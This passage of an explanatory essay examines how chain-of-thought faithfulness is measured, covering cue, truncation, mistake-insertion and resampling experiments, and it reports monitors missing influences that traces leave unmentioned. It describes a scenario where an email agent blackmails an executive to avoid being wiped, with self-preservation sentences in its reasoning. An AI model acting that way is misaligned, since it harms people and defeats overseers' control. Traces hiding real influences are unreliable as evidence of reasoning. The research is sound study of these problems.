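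An indirect effect therefore doesn't show that a trace is complete, and Barez and colleagues had already distinguished completeness from causal influence. But it does count against their stronger claim that traces "often operate as post-hoc rationalisations". They support this claim with a trigonometry problem in which the prompt supplied the answer 4. The model invented a derivation ending in 4, and an analysis of its internals indicated that the derivation had little effect on the answer. The partial traces in *Thought Branches* suggest that this case isn't typical. Macar and colleagues add that cues fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which would be odd if the model just took the cued answer and then defended it.

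Compression is a weaker excuse for leaving the cue out of a trace. It explains why a trace might skip a multiplication that everyone knows, but a good summary should include the cue because it changed the answer. A better excuse is that the cue slightly biased many small choices, so that no single step contains its influence and there may be nothing definite to report.

How much the omission matters depends on what people want from the trace. Someone checking the train's arrival time can find the rounding error in c1 without knowing about the colleague, but they can't learn from the trace whether the model gives in to colleagues. Mediation helps with checking the answer because an error that passes through the text can be found there.

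### Influential attributes that traces don't mention

Planted cues are artificial, but a chain of thought can also mediate the effect of ordinary information without mentioning it. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records. They used cases that the model almost never diagnosed correctly without a chain of thought, removed one attribute at a time, and compared how often it reached the right diagnosis.

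If the model is right with probability p1 when the attribute is present and p0 when it is absent, at least (p1 − p0) / p1 of the correct answers must depend at least partly on the attribute. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and the attribute "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never presented either attribute as part of the reasoning. The judge in this study was also more reliable, agreeing with the researchers on 93 to 95% of 498 labels.

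Bürger and colleagues then inserted the attribute but kept the trace written without it and the model's internal states for that trace. The direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. These ratios are approximate because they measured the direct effect at the point where the model had settled on an answer and the total effect at the end of the full trace. Still, most of the attribute's influence seems to have required a change in the reasoning, and reading that reasoning would not have revealed the influence.

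Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical apart from the name and email address. They grouped similar sentences from the reasoning traces and used a regression to estimate how much of the difference in decisions between Black female and White male names these sentences accounted for. The average over eight résumés was 77.5%, and the result was significant for five. Traces almost never mention racial or gender bias. Some of the sentences that most reduced the chance of an interview described the candidate as overqualified, which a recruiter could easily accept as the real reason.

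A cue's influence is also harder for a monitor to detect when the text doesn't mention the cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad had GPT-4.1-mini rate how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had steered a decision. They scored it by how often it rated a steered run above a clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.05 to 0.22 lower when the text didn't mention the cue, whether the monitor read the trace or only the visible response. Telling the monitor what steered reasoning tends to look like did not close this gap.

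## Choosing the replacement reasoning

To measure the natural indirect effect, an experimenter replaces the original trace with one that the tested model wrote for x1. Many tests of chain of thought never change the question. Instead, the experimenter shortens the trace, rewords it, inserts a mistake or has the model regenerate part of it, then checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the model causally relies on the trace. But these tests don't measure how much of a question's effect goes through the trace, because that also depends on how the question changes what the model writes.

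The tests also differ in what they replace and in who writes the text after the change. In every row of this table, the model answers the original question.

| Intervention | What changes | What stays | Who writes the rest of the trace | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | the end of the trace disappears | the opening steps | nobody | whether the model needed the missing steps to give this answer |
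| Filler | dots replace every step | at most the length | nobody | whether extra tokens help when they have no content |
| Paraphrase | the wording | the meaning | the tested model, or nobody | whether the exact wording matters |
| Inserted mistake | one step | the steps before it | the tested model, or nobody | whether the error reaches the answer |
| Trace for another question | the whole trace | only the question | nobody | how the answer changes if the trace changes as it would with the question |
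| Counterfactual trace by another model | the whole trace | only the question | nobody | whether the model responds to a text that supports another answer |
| Resampling | one step and everything after it | the steps before it | the tested model | how the answer changes if the model takes another step that it might have taken anyway |

Replacement reasoning gives the natural indirect effect only if it is the trace the tested model wrote for another question. Which model wrote the trace can matter a great deal, as it did when Paul and colleagues gave GPT-4's traces to ChatGPT in place of its own.

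To keep a trace the same, an experimenter can fix only its text or also fix the model's internal states at each word. If the experimenter only pastes the old text under a changed question, the model processes it again, and its internal states can reflect the change. In their thyroid study, Bürger and colleagues at first fixed both the text and the internal states. When they fixed only the text, the direct effect of the thyroxine query rose from about 14% to about 22% of the total effect, while that of the patient's sex hardly changed.

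### Four tests from 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) proposed tests that truncate the reasoning, insert mistakes, paraphrase it, or replace it with filler. The tests are still in use, but the results are dated. The main model had 175 billion parameters and was trained with human feedback, and its reasoning traces averaged only four sentences.

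The researchers used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 traces per question. After each trace, they used a fixed prompt to ask the model for the single most likely answer, and read its probability for each option.

For truncation, they cut each trace before the first sentence and after every sentence, and checked whether the answer matched the one given after the full trace. They summarised the results as an area over the curve, which is roughly the share of answers that differ, averaged over the cutting points. A score of 0 means cutting the trace never changes the answer.

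To insert a mistake, another language model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain an error. The tested model then wrote the rest of the trace and answered. In one example, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% own at least four. The altered sentence has 20% instead of 24%. The model continued to 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues write that the model often picks the closest option in such cases, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. A model that followed the error and then picked the closest option would have answered correctly, and the test would have counted the mistake as having no effect.

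| Task | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
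| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the answer in more than 60% of cases on AQuA but in fewer than 10% on the three science sets. These scores were largely unrelated to how much the trace improved accuracy. On LogiQA, accuracy rose by only one point, yet the truncation score was the second highest. A trace can change many answers without improving accuracy if it makes about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

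The mistake score is higher than the truncation score on every task, but resampling may explain part of the difference. After the mistake, the model samples a new continuation, which can end in a different answer even without a mistake. Lanham and colleagues compared the result with the original trace. Comparing it with a new continuation sampled from the same point without the mistake would have separated the effect of the mistake from that of resampling.

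The filler test replaced the trace with dots, up to the length of the longest trace sampled for that question. Accuracy did not rise on any task and fell slightly on some, so the extra computation from a longer text did not explain why reasoning helped. This result is for a model that had never learned to use dots. Kang and colleagues cite later work by Pfau and colleagues (2024), in which some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

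In the paraphrase test, a model that couldn't see the question reworded the opening sentences of the reasoning, and the tested model continued from there. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks. This is evidence against a hidden code that makes answers more accurate. It is weaker evidence against a code that carries something else, such as a colleague's preference, because individual answers can change while overall accuracy stays the same.

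To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues measured only how often the answer changed when the model had no trace, because this predicted the other scores well. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On six of them, its answer changed more often than that of any other size, including smaller models, which gained little from reasoning. On addition problems, the answer changed less often for larger models and more often for longer sums. They conclude that smaller models may reason more faithfully. Larger models needed the trace less, but a model that can do without a trace may still use one when it has it.

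Later researchers have kept these tests and varied the details. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied them to reasoning that splits a question into smaller ones, and found that errors changed the answer much more often than in an ordinary chain of thought. *LIFT* (2025) scores truncation by the drop in the log-probability of the answer a,

log p(a | x, c) − log p(a | x, c before step i),

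which registers changes too small to flip the answer.

An average over many truncated traces may not show how individual traces behave. In the thyroid study, the average probability of the right diagnosis rose steadily as the trace grew longer, but in most individual traces it jumped at one point.

### One addition, three verdicts

The choice of intervention can reverse the conclusion about a model. One of the traces that Kang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b adds 111 and 435. It splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5, then computes 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, and 541 + 5 = 546, which it gives as the sum.

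The researchers made 256 versions of this trace that differed only in the numbers. The number 511 appears twice, once as a result and once as the start of the next step. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the model uses this number.

| Edit | Sign that the model followed the edit | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the second 511 to 611 | the next result is 641 | 21.1% |
| Change both to 611 | the next result is 641 | 100% |
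| Change one number and let the model finish the trace | the final answer is wrong | 3.3% or 11.7% |

The first row suggests that the model mostly ignores its written intermediate result, the second that it depends on it completely, and the third that errors in the trace hardly ever matter. (The third row pools edits at 12 positions in the trace. The lower figure comes from the 60 continuations labelled by hand, the higher one from a language model that labelled all 3,072.)

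Changing both copies puts the false sum "111 + 400 = 611" in the trace, and the model follows it every time. Changing only one copy makes the trace contradict itself, and the model seems to react to that contradiction rather than to the bad arithmetic. When the researchers changed the second 511 and the "111 + 400" that leads to it, the model followed the edit in 52.7% of cases, presumably because less of the remaining text supported 511.

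Kang and colleagues suggest that when the copies disagree, the model infers the intermediate result from the original numbers and their correct total. They regard this as justification rather than reasoning. But the model may be relying on the parts of the text that still agree with each other, as a careful reader would with a misprint.

The last row differs for another reason. In the first two experiments, the researchers supplied the text up to the equals sign and read off the next number, so the model could not write "wait" and go back. In the last experiment, the model could correct the error, and it usually did.

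If the aim is to learn what happens when the model makes its own mistake, changing both copies is the closest imitation. In a separate check, the model copied an altered number into the next step every time, so its own wrong result would normally appear in both places. But that check covers only the next number, and the model might still catch the error later.

### Handwritten and resampled text

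The model might never write the edited trace itself, and it may not behave normally when given strange text. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text at that point and off-policy if not, and they tested whether the difference matters.

They used two scenarios in which a model working as an email agent may threaten someone with private information (blackmail) or report that person (whistleblowing). In the blackmail scenario, taken from Lynch and colleagues (2025), the agent reads that an executive will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. The researchers inserted a sentence into the trace that might discourage such behaviour, for example by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative. The sentence came from one of four sources:

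- the researchers wrote it by hand
- another model had written it
- the same model had written it in a different context
- the same model wrote it at that point in the trace

For the last source, they sampled possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning, identified by comparing their numerical representations.

Sentences from the first three sources had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. The results were similar when the researchers chose the positions at random instead of picking the most influential ones.

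They also had a judge compare the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 characters after it. Each cell gives the share of insertions that had no effect, then the share that changed the model's plan. The third column comes from a similar experiment on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
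| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the immediate plan only slightly more often than handwritten ones, so most of the difference in outcomes must arise later, perhaps because the model returns to its old plan after a handwritten sentence. In mathematics, handwritten sentences changed the plan most often, and resampled ones most often had no effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

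It is less clear why the resampled sentences work better. A language model's next words depend only on the text so far, so a handwritten sentence has the same effect as an identical resampled one. In this experiment, though, the sentences differed. One handwritten insertion is a vague question about "the potential consequences of this action", and it comes in the wrong place, just after the model has written that it will list the emails in order. One resampled insertion, "However, that's speculative", is a relevant objection to the far-fetched idea before it about who might have a passcode. Handwritten objections to the plan at hand might work just as well.

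Macar and colleagues partly answer this by also having an AI agent write sentences while it could see the probability the model assigned to them. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones, so being probable is not enough to match their effect. The answer is only partial because a probable sentence can still be irrelevant.

Resampling can only test steps that the model sometimes takes. If the model never expresses doubt at some point in the trace, there is no on-policy doubt to insert there. This matters for mediation because the experimenter pastes the trace c1 under x0, although the model wrote it in a different context. The model might well have written c1 under x0 too if the two questions differ only by a colleague's remark, but almost certainly not if one question is about Vulcan and the other about Neptune. Adding a small cue therefore keeps a splicing experiment much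 closer to the model's normal behaviour than replacing the whole question does.

Another reply is to defend unnatural edits. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, note that deployed models often receive wrong steps they didn't write, for instance in tool output, a retrieved document or another AI agent's reasoning. Testing whether such text changes the answer is useful, but it measures how easily outside text can mislead a model. A model could resist a planted error and still depend heavily on its own reasoning.

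### Edits that the model repairs

Jia and Mu altered one step of a trace, removed everything after it and had the model continue. They used 7,691 questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in several steps, which gave 21,238 continuations. Some edits changed a number or an operation, and others inserted a misleading sentence, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct.

| Questions | Accuracy without edits | Continuations that ended in a wrong answer because of the edit |
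|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model followed errors more often on tasks it found harder, which fits the older finding that models rely less on a trace when they don't need one. Of the variation their analysis explains, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% to task difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of edit. But their figures suggest that the kind of edit can matter more than this. On multistep arithmetic, changing numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases, while misleading sentences did so in at most 24.2% of cases on the three computational tasks, including multistep arithmetic.

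When the model still gives the right answer, it may have ignored the error or openly corrected it. A supervisor would want to know which, but Jia and Mu could not classify these cases consistently. They had a language model sort them with four different prompts, and the share it classified as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed in every case on whether the error had led to a wrong answer.

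The reliable part of the classification is therefore the least informative. Kang and colleagues make this objection to Lanham and colleagues' mistake test, which gives opposite scores to two models that both use their written reasoning. One model writes "wait" and fixes an error, and the other carries the error through to a wrong answer.

Jia and Mu let the model continue the trace because asking for the answer in a new turn would let it solve the problem again from the question. The model can do much the same in a continuation, though any new steps are at least visible. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) makes small random changes to the numbers in a trace and has the model answer immediately. This prevents the model from correcting the numbers in writing, but it can still correct them internally.

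### Tools that change what they measure

In experiments at Brown University, Kang and colleagues studied internal repair. They froze the model's attention, and they also tested whether the model still resists an edit introduced only partway through its processing.

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Kang and colleagues changed the model's internal representation of the number, one layer at a time, instead of changing the number in the text. When they made the change between layers 5 and 19, the model mostly gave the result that fits the edit, but when they made it at earlier or later layers, the model mostly gave the original result. They infer that the early layers check the text for problems, so a change made after that check goes undetected.

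In another test, Kang and colleagues took a direction that other researchers had linked to backtracking and subtracted it from the edited number's representation. The model then followed the edit in 56.6% of cases instead of 21.1%, while subtracting random directions of similar size made no real difference. But on average, the backtracking direction was no stronger in the representations of edited numbers than in those of unedited ones, and they call the result inconclusive.

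They conclude that an experiment on a reasoning step can change the role of that step, and so can't show what the step does in an ordinary run. Their evidence for a change is good, but it is harder to say which of their numbers is closest to the truth, because the internal interventions are also unnatural. A middle-layer edit combines an altered number with early processing of the original one, which never happens in normal use. Freezing attention can also do damage. Freezing it at the step where the model first states the final sum made the model less likely to follow an edit, even when the attention patterns came from unedited runs.

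The problem is probably worst for small, local edits to easy arithmetic, where the rest of the text makes an error obvious. A complete trace that the model wrote for a slightly different question contains no planted contradiction. It may still conflict with the original question, but there is little to detect if the two questions differ only in a colleague's remark.

### Later steps that restore the answer

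Suppose an experimenter changes the first 511 in the addition to 611 and leaves everything else unchanged. The trace still contains 541 + 5 = 546 and gives the sum as 546, so the model will very likely answer 546. That answer doesn't show whether the 511 mattered when the model wrote the later steps. An early step affects the answer largely through the steps after it, and keeping those steps fixed blocks this indirect effect, just as prescribing a trace blocks the indirect effect of a question.

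One obvious remedy is to change all the later steps to match, which is feasible in arithmetic but hard in ordinary prose. Another is to delete the later steps and have the model write new ones, but the model may then bring back the idea that the experimenter removed.

Macar and colleagues deal with the second problem by removing the idea repeatedly. They resample from a sentence's position and find the most similar sentence in the new text. If it is similar enough, they resample from that sentence's position, repeating this until the idea no longer appears. The number of rounds is the original sentence's resilience. They did this for four open reasoning models in the blackmail scenario, with 20 traces per model that led to blackmail and 100 new continuations from each sentence.

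Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, fewer than any other category. The researchers then compared the model's actions when such a sentence was present with its actions when the idea never came back. The difference was only about 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Sentences that set out a plan had a much larger effect. With only one round of resampling, all categories had looked about equally important.

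The comparison is biased because it keeps only the traces in which an idea never returns. A trace that never mentions a plan to blackmail anyone will rarely end in blackmail, whatever caused the model to drop the plan. The large effect of planning sentences is therefore partly a result of the method. The same bias would tend to exaggerate the effect of self-preservation sentences, which makes their near-zero effect more convincing. Inserting extra sentences about self-preservation, whether handwritten or resampled, also had almost no effect.

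Macar and colleagues don't claim to settle whether the models act to preserve themselves. Such a motive could affect their internal processing without depending on any sentence in the trace.

### Traces that state their conclusion

Most traces state the answer at the end, and a model can copy it, as in the cue experiments. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the opening of each trace because a paraphrase of the whole trace would have kept the stated answer, and the model would have repeated it.

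In Kang and colleagues' arithmetic traces, the sum appears once as the result and again in a reminder of what to output. The model always gave the original answer when the researchers changed only the reminder, but it gave the altered answer in 99.2% of cases when they changed both.

Resampling gives the opposite result. In the hiring experiment by Macar and colleagues, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time, but its measured effect was tiny. If an experimenter deletes it, the model writes something equivalent, because the earlier text has already determined the answer. So a conclusion can account for nearly all of the effect when the experimenter replaces it with its opposite, but almost none when the model rewrites it.

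Removing the conclusion from both traces before splicing prevents copying, but it isn't always clear where the conclusion begins. In the addition example, "541 + 5 =" reveals the answer almost as plainly as "the sum is 546". It is more informative to cut c0 and c1 at several points and report the effects at each, because this shows whether the indirect effect builds up over the reasoning or appears only in the last line.

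### Which models outsiders can test

Splicing requires control over the model's entire input, including the markers around its reasoning. Anyone with the model's weights has this control. The experiments above used open models such as gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, all from 2025 or earlier. The same methods work on any newer model with public weights.

When a model is available only through a company's service, the company decides what outsiders can do. If the company shows the full trace but doesn't let users supply their own, users can still sample many traces for the same question and measure how the answer varies with the trace. But these samples include only traces the model writes for that question, so they can't provide Y(x0, c1) when c1 is a trace the model would write only with the cue.

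If the service hides the trace or returns only a summary, outsiders can measure the total effect of a cue but can't divide it into direct and indirect effects. They can check whether the summary mentions the cue, but a summary that doesn't may have left out a mention that was in the trace. Pasting the summary into the user's message doesn't solve the problem, because it becomes part of the question and the model writes new hidden reasoning in response. Even if the summary could be put in the trace's place, it would be a paraphrase, and its effect could differ from that of the original.

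Outsiders can instead ask the model to reason in its visible answer and then edit that text, but it isn't the hidden reasoning and may play a different role. Evidence about hidden traces has to come from the developer or from researchers the developer gives access to. Lanham and colleagues had this kind of access in 2023, when nearly all of them worked at Anthropic and they tested models that the company had not released.

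## Necessity and sufficiency of the written reasoning

In the cue example, the trace accounts for 67% or 17% of the cue's effect, depending on the baseline. In Pearl's interpretation, the larger figure measures how far the trace, as the mediator, is necessary for the effect. It is based on the total effect minus the natural direct effect, 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, which is the part that would disappear if the cue couldn't change the trace. The smaller figure measures how far the trace is sufficient, and is based on the natural indirect effect, 0.10, which the changed trace produces without any cue in the question.

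His exam example shows why someone might want both figures. The training programme raises the pass rate by 46 percentage points. About 30% of this gain would be lost if the programme no longer got students to do more homework, which is the figure a school needs if it wants to cut homework. If the school instead wants to replace the programme with a cheaper scheme that only gets students to do the extra homework, it needs to know that the scheme would achieve about 8% of the gain.

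For a language model, necessity measures how much replacing the trace would reduce the effect of the colleague's remark. Replacing c1 with c0 while leaving the remark in the question lowers the probability of B from 0.80 to 0.40. Sufficiency measures how much of the effect remains if the remark is deleted after the model has finished reasoning. The probability of B is then 0.30, compared with 0.20 if the remark had never been there.

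### Two extreme models

Suppose one model answers B only if both the colleague and the trace favour B, and another answers B if either does. In ordinary runs, both models always answer B with the cue and never without it.

| | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Y(x0, c0) | 0 | 0 |
| Y(x1, c0) | 0 | 1 |
| Y(x0, c1) | 0 | 1 |
| Y(x1, c1) | 1 | 1 |
| Total effect | 1 | 1 |
| NDE | 0 | 1 |
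| NIE (sufficiency) | 0 | 1 |
| Total effect − NDE (necessity) | 1 | 0 |

The trace's share of the total effect, as measured by the NIE alone, is zero in the "both" model and 100% in the "either" model. When measured by the total effect minus the NDE, the share is 100% in the "both" model and zero in the "either" model, because repairing the trace always prevents the wrong answer in the "both" model and never does in the "either" model.

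Necessity minus sufficiency equals the interaction, so the two measures are equal when there is no interaction. The interaction is 1 for the "both" model, −1 for the "either" model and 0.30 in the cue example.

Averages over a test set can hide these differences. Necessity and sufficiency are both 0.5 if a model behaves like the "both" model on half the questions and the "either" model on the rest, but also if half its answers depend only on the trace and half only on the question. The four average outcomes are the same in these two cases as well, so a paper would have to report the outcomes for each question to tell the cases apart.

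### The probability that a trace made the difference

After a run that ended in B, someone may want to know whether the trace produced that particular answer. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study three probabilities for questions of this kind. Applied to the trace, with the cue left in the question, they are:

- probability of necessity (PN): given that the model had c1 and answered B, the chance that it would not have answered B with c0
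- probability of sufficiency (PS): given that the model had c0 and did not answer B, the chance that it would have answered B with c1
- probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS): the chance that it would answer B with c1 and something else with c0

Each definition compares two outcomes of the same run, and a run has only one. Frequencies therefore give a range. Let p1 be the probability of B with c1 and p0 the probability with c0. If the choice of trace is unrelated to how the model would respond, as it is when an experimenter pastes the traces in at random, then

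max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0),

PN = PNS / p1 and PS = PNS / (1 − p0).

In the cue example, p1 is 0.80 and p0 is 0.40. PNS therefore lies between 0.40 and 0.60, PN between 0.50 and 0.75, and PS between 0.67 and 1. Each takes its lowest value if switching from c0 to c1 never changes the model's answer from B to something else. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention".

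The lower limit for PN is (p1 − p0) / p1, the formula that Bürger and colleagues used for patient attributes. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often assigned responsibility for an exposure if it more than doubles the risk of harm, which puts PN above one half. The rounding trace exactly doubles the probability of B, so it falls just short of that standard.

When the answer is sampled, PN also depends on what counts as the same run. A sampler can choose an answer by dividing the scale from 0 to 1 among the options and drawing a random number. Suppose option B always starts at 0 and ends at 0.80 with c1 and at 0.40 with c0. If both traces use the same number, a number below 0.40 gives B with either trace, a number between 0.40 and 0.80 gives B only with c1, and PN is 0.50. If the model draws a fresh number for each trace, PN is 0.60. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases,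 so PN partly depends on the sampler. Always taking the most probable answer avoids this. PN is then the fraction of the questions answered B with c1 that the model answers differently with c0.

These terms don't match Pearl's interpretation of mediation. His necessary part, 0.40, is the smallest possible PNS with the cue present, and his sufficient part, 0.10, is the smallest possible PNS with the cue absent. Anyone reporting the "necessity" of a trace should specify which quantity they mean.

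### Removing unnecessary steps

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use these probabilities to shorten traces. They apply sufficiency to the whole trace, as the chance that inserting it would turn a wrong answer into the right one. They apply necessity to a single step, as the chance that a right answer would become wrong if the step were replaced and the model rewrote everything after it. Their procedure is:

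1. Check that the trace leads to the right answer, and prune it only if it does.
2. Take one step, remove it and everything after it, and have a model write a different step and continue from there, k times.
3. Have a validation model give each continuation a score V, which reflects its coherence and logic as well as its answer.
4. Estimate the step's PNS as 1 minus the average of V, and drop the step if this is below a threshold.

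The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-72B, which wrote its own replacement steps, and for DeepSeek-R1, whose replacement steps came from DeepSeek-V3. MATH-500 and AIME contain harder mathematics than GSM8K.

| Model and questions | Steps | Length in words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 8.1 → 2.0 | 114 → 27 | 90.0% → 97.0% |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 9.2 → 5.1 | 282 → 169 | 82.6% → 87.4% |
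| Qwen, AIME | 12.5 → 12.3 | 531 → 523 | 16.7% → 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GSM8K | 6.7 → 3.2 | 452 → 135 | 99.0% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 29.7 → 6.1 | 829 → 215 | 93.2% → 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 157.8 → 68.3 | 3,053 → 1,639 | 79.2% → 92.6% |

The reduction in trace length is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. The procedure needs the right answer as an input and, as printed, prunes only traces that already reach that answer, so pruning can't explain why wrong answers became right. Accuracy may have risen because the repeated continuations gave the model extra attempts at each problem.

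Tests on new questions are fairer. When Yu and colleagues put pruned traces in the prompt as examples, DeepSeek-V3's responses on MATH-500 shrank from 599 words to 137 and its accuracy rose from 93.2% to 96.2%. Qwen-2.5-72B's responses also got shorter, but its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.2%. The prompt also told the models to leave out redundant steps, so the results can't be attributed to the examples alone.

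They also trained three small reasoning models on 1,229 pruned traces and compared them with models trained on the unpruned versions. On MATH-500, Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 85.8% before training, 59.8% after training on unpruned traces and 86.7% after training on pruned ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was more accurate after training on unpruned traces than on pruned ones (81.6% against 78.2%), but its responses were 60% longer.

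The PNS estimate is exact only if the original trace always leads to the right answer. Yu and colleagues treat this condition as met if the trace gives the right answer when they run it. Suppose the model is right in 70% of runs whether it has the original step or a replacement, so the step makes no difference on average. If V only checks the answer, the step still gets a score of 0.30. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, its true PNS could be anything from 0 to 0.30.

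The procedure also differs from the definition. The definition replaces a step with an incorrect one, but the procedure prompts the model to continue solving the problem, with one version also requiring the next step to differ in meaning from the original. In the timetable example, the model could replace "1 hour 35, so 15:40 plus 35 minutes" with "100 minutes less 5, so 16:20 minus 5 minutes" and still reach 16:15. The procedure would then mark the original step as unnecessary because there is another way to reach the answer, even though the model may have used that step when it was present.

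### Needing a trace and using one

A model may need to write something to answer correctly, and it may use what it has written. An experimenter can test for need by comparing accuracy with and without a trace, and for use by changing the trace but not the question and checking whether the answer changes.

Earlier results show that how much a trace improves accuracy can differ from how much the answer depends on the trace's content. The model that Lanham and colleagues tested on LogiQA gained only one point of accuracy from its traces, yet cutting them short often changed its answer. GPT-4 needed a trace on GSM8K, but scrambling the numbers in the trace had little effect on accuracy, so the model presumably used the trace's plan and took the numbers from the question.

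Jia and Mu make a similar distinction. In their view, cutting a trace short tests whether the model needs it, while their own method, planting an error and having the model continue, tests whether the trace constrains what the model does next. They call traces that constrain the model "load-bearing" and those that don't "decorative", and argue that traces become load-bearing as tasks get harder.

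### Task difficulty

Gemma-2-9B followed planted errors to a wrong answer far more often on BIG-Bench Hard than on GSM8K. That comparison also varies the kind of error, because Jia and Mu at first altered numbers and operations on GSM8K and inserted misleading sentences elsewhere. Their better evidence holds one of these constant:

- The same five kinds of misleading sentence caused 12 to 24 points more wrong answers on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU.
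- Across 29 MMLU subjects with the same format, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts".
- Misleading sentences that asserted a wrong number on GSM8K caused wrong answers in 6.5% of 5,400 continuations, close to the 3.9% for altered numbers and operations.
- Altered numbers caused wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on multistep arithmetic, about 16 times the GSM8K rate.

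The last comparison needs care, because altered numbers caused wrong answers in fewer than 20% of cases on logic and counting tasks. An altered number does the most damage when the answer depends on calculating with it. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty, but they add factors to their analysis one at a time, which credits any variation that the factors share to the one added first. If they added difficulty first, as the order of their results suggests, its share is probably too high.

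Scoring errors also exaggerate the trend. In a random sample labelled by two people, planted errors led to wrong answers in 0% of cases on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BIG-Bench Hard. Automatic scoring had given 44% for BIG-Bench Hard, mainly because it marked some correct answers as wrong when the answer was a word or a letter. With the human labels, the order of the datasets stays the same, but the gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard is much smaller.

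Jia and Mu repeated the experiment on two other models. Each cell gives accuracy without edits, then the share of continuations in which the error led to a wrong answer.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5% / 3.9% | 74.8% / 22.3% | 57.9% / 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% / 12.4% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 40.1% / 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5% / 5.1% | 52.4% / 2.7% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

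Llama shows the same order as Gemma, but accuracy alone doesn't predict how often a model follows an error. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard have similar accuracy, yet Gemma followed the error more than three times as often. The DeepSeek model had the lowest accuracy on two of the three datasets and the lowest rate of following errors on two of the three. Jia and Mu attribute the low rate to training that teaches reasoning models to check their work. They also kept only DeepSeek traces with at least four steps, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those of the other models.

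They conclude that on easy tasks the model's answer does not depend on its written reasoning, so a monitor gains no information from the trace. On hard tasks, errors in the reasoning carry over into the answer, so a monitor has to catch them before the model gives its answer. The problem on hard tasks seems manageable, since a developer can have a monitor check the finished trace before anyone acts on the answer.

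The conclusion about easy tasks goes beyond the evidence. According to Jia and Mu, a model's recovery from an altered step shows that "the written CoT did not causally determine the output". The recovery shows only that the altered step didn't determine the answer in the altered run. In the ordinary run, the model may have taken its answer directly from the written CoT.

### Overdetermined answers

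The planted-error test is a version of the legal but-for test, which counts A as a cause of B if B wouldn't have happened without A. A but-for test can miss a cause if something else would have produced the same result. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. In overdetermination, several causes operate and each would be enough alone, as when two fatal shots hit someone at the same moment. In preemption, one cause produces the result and prevents another from operating.

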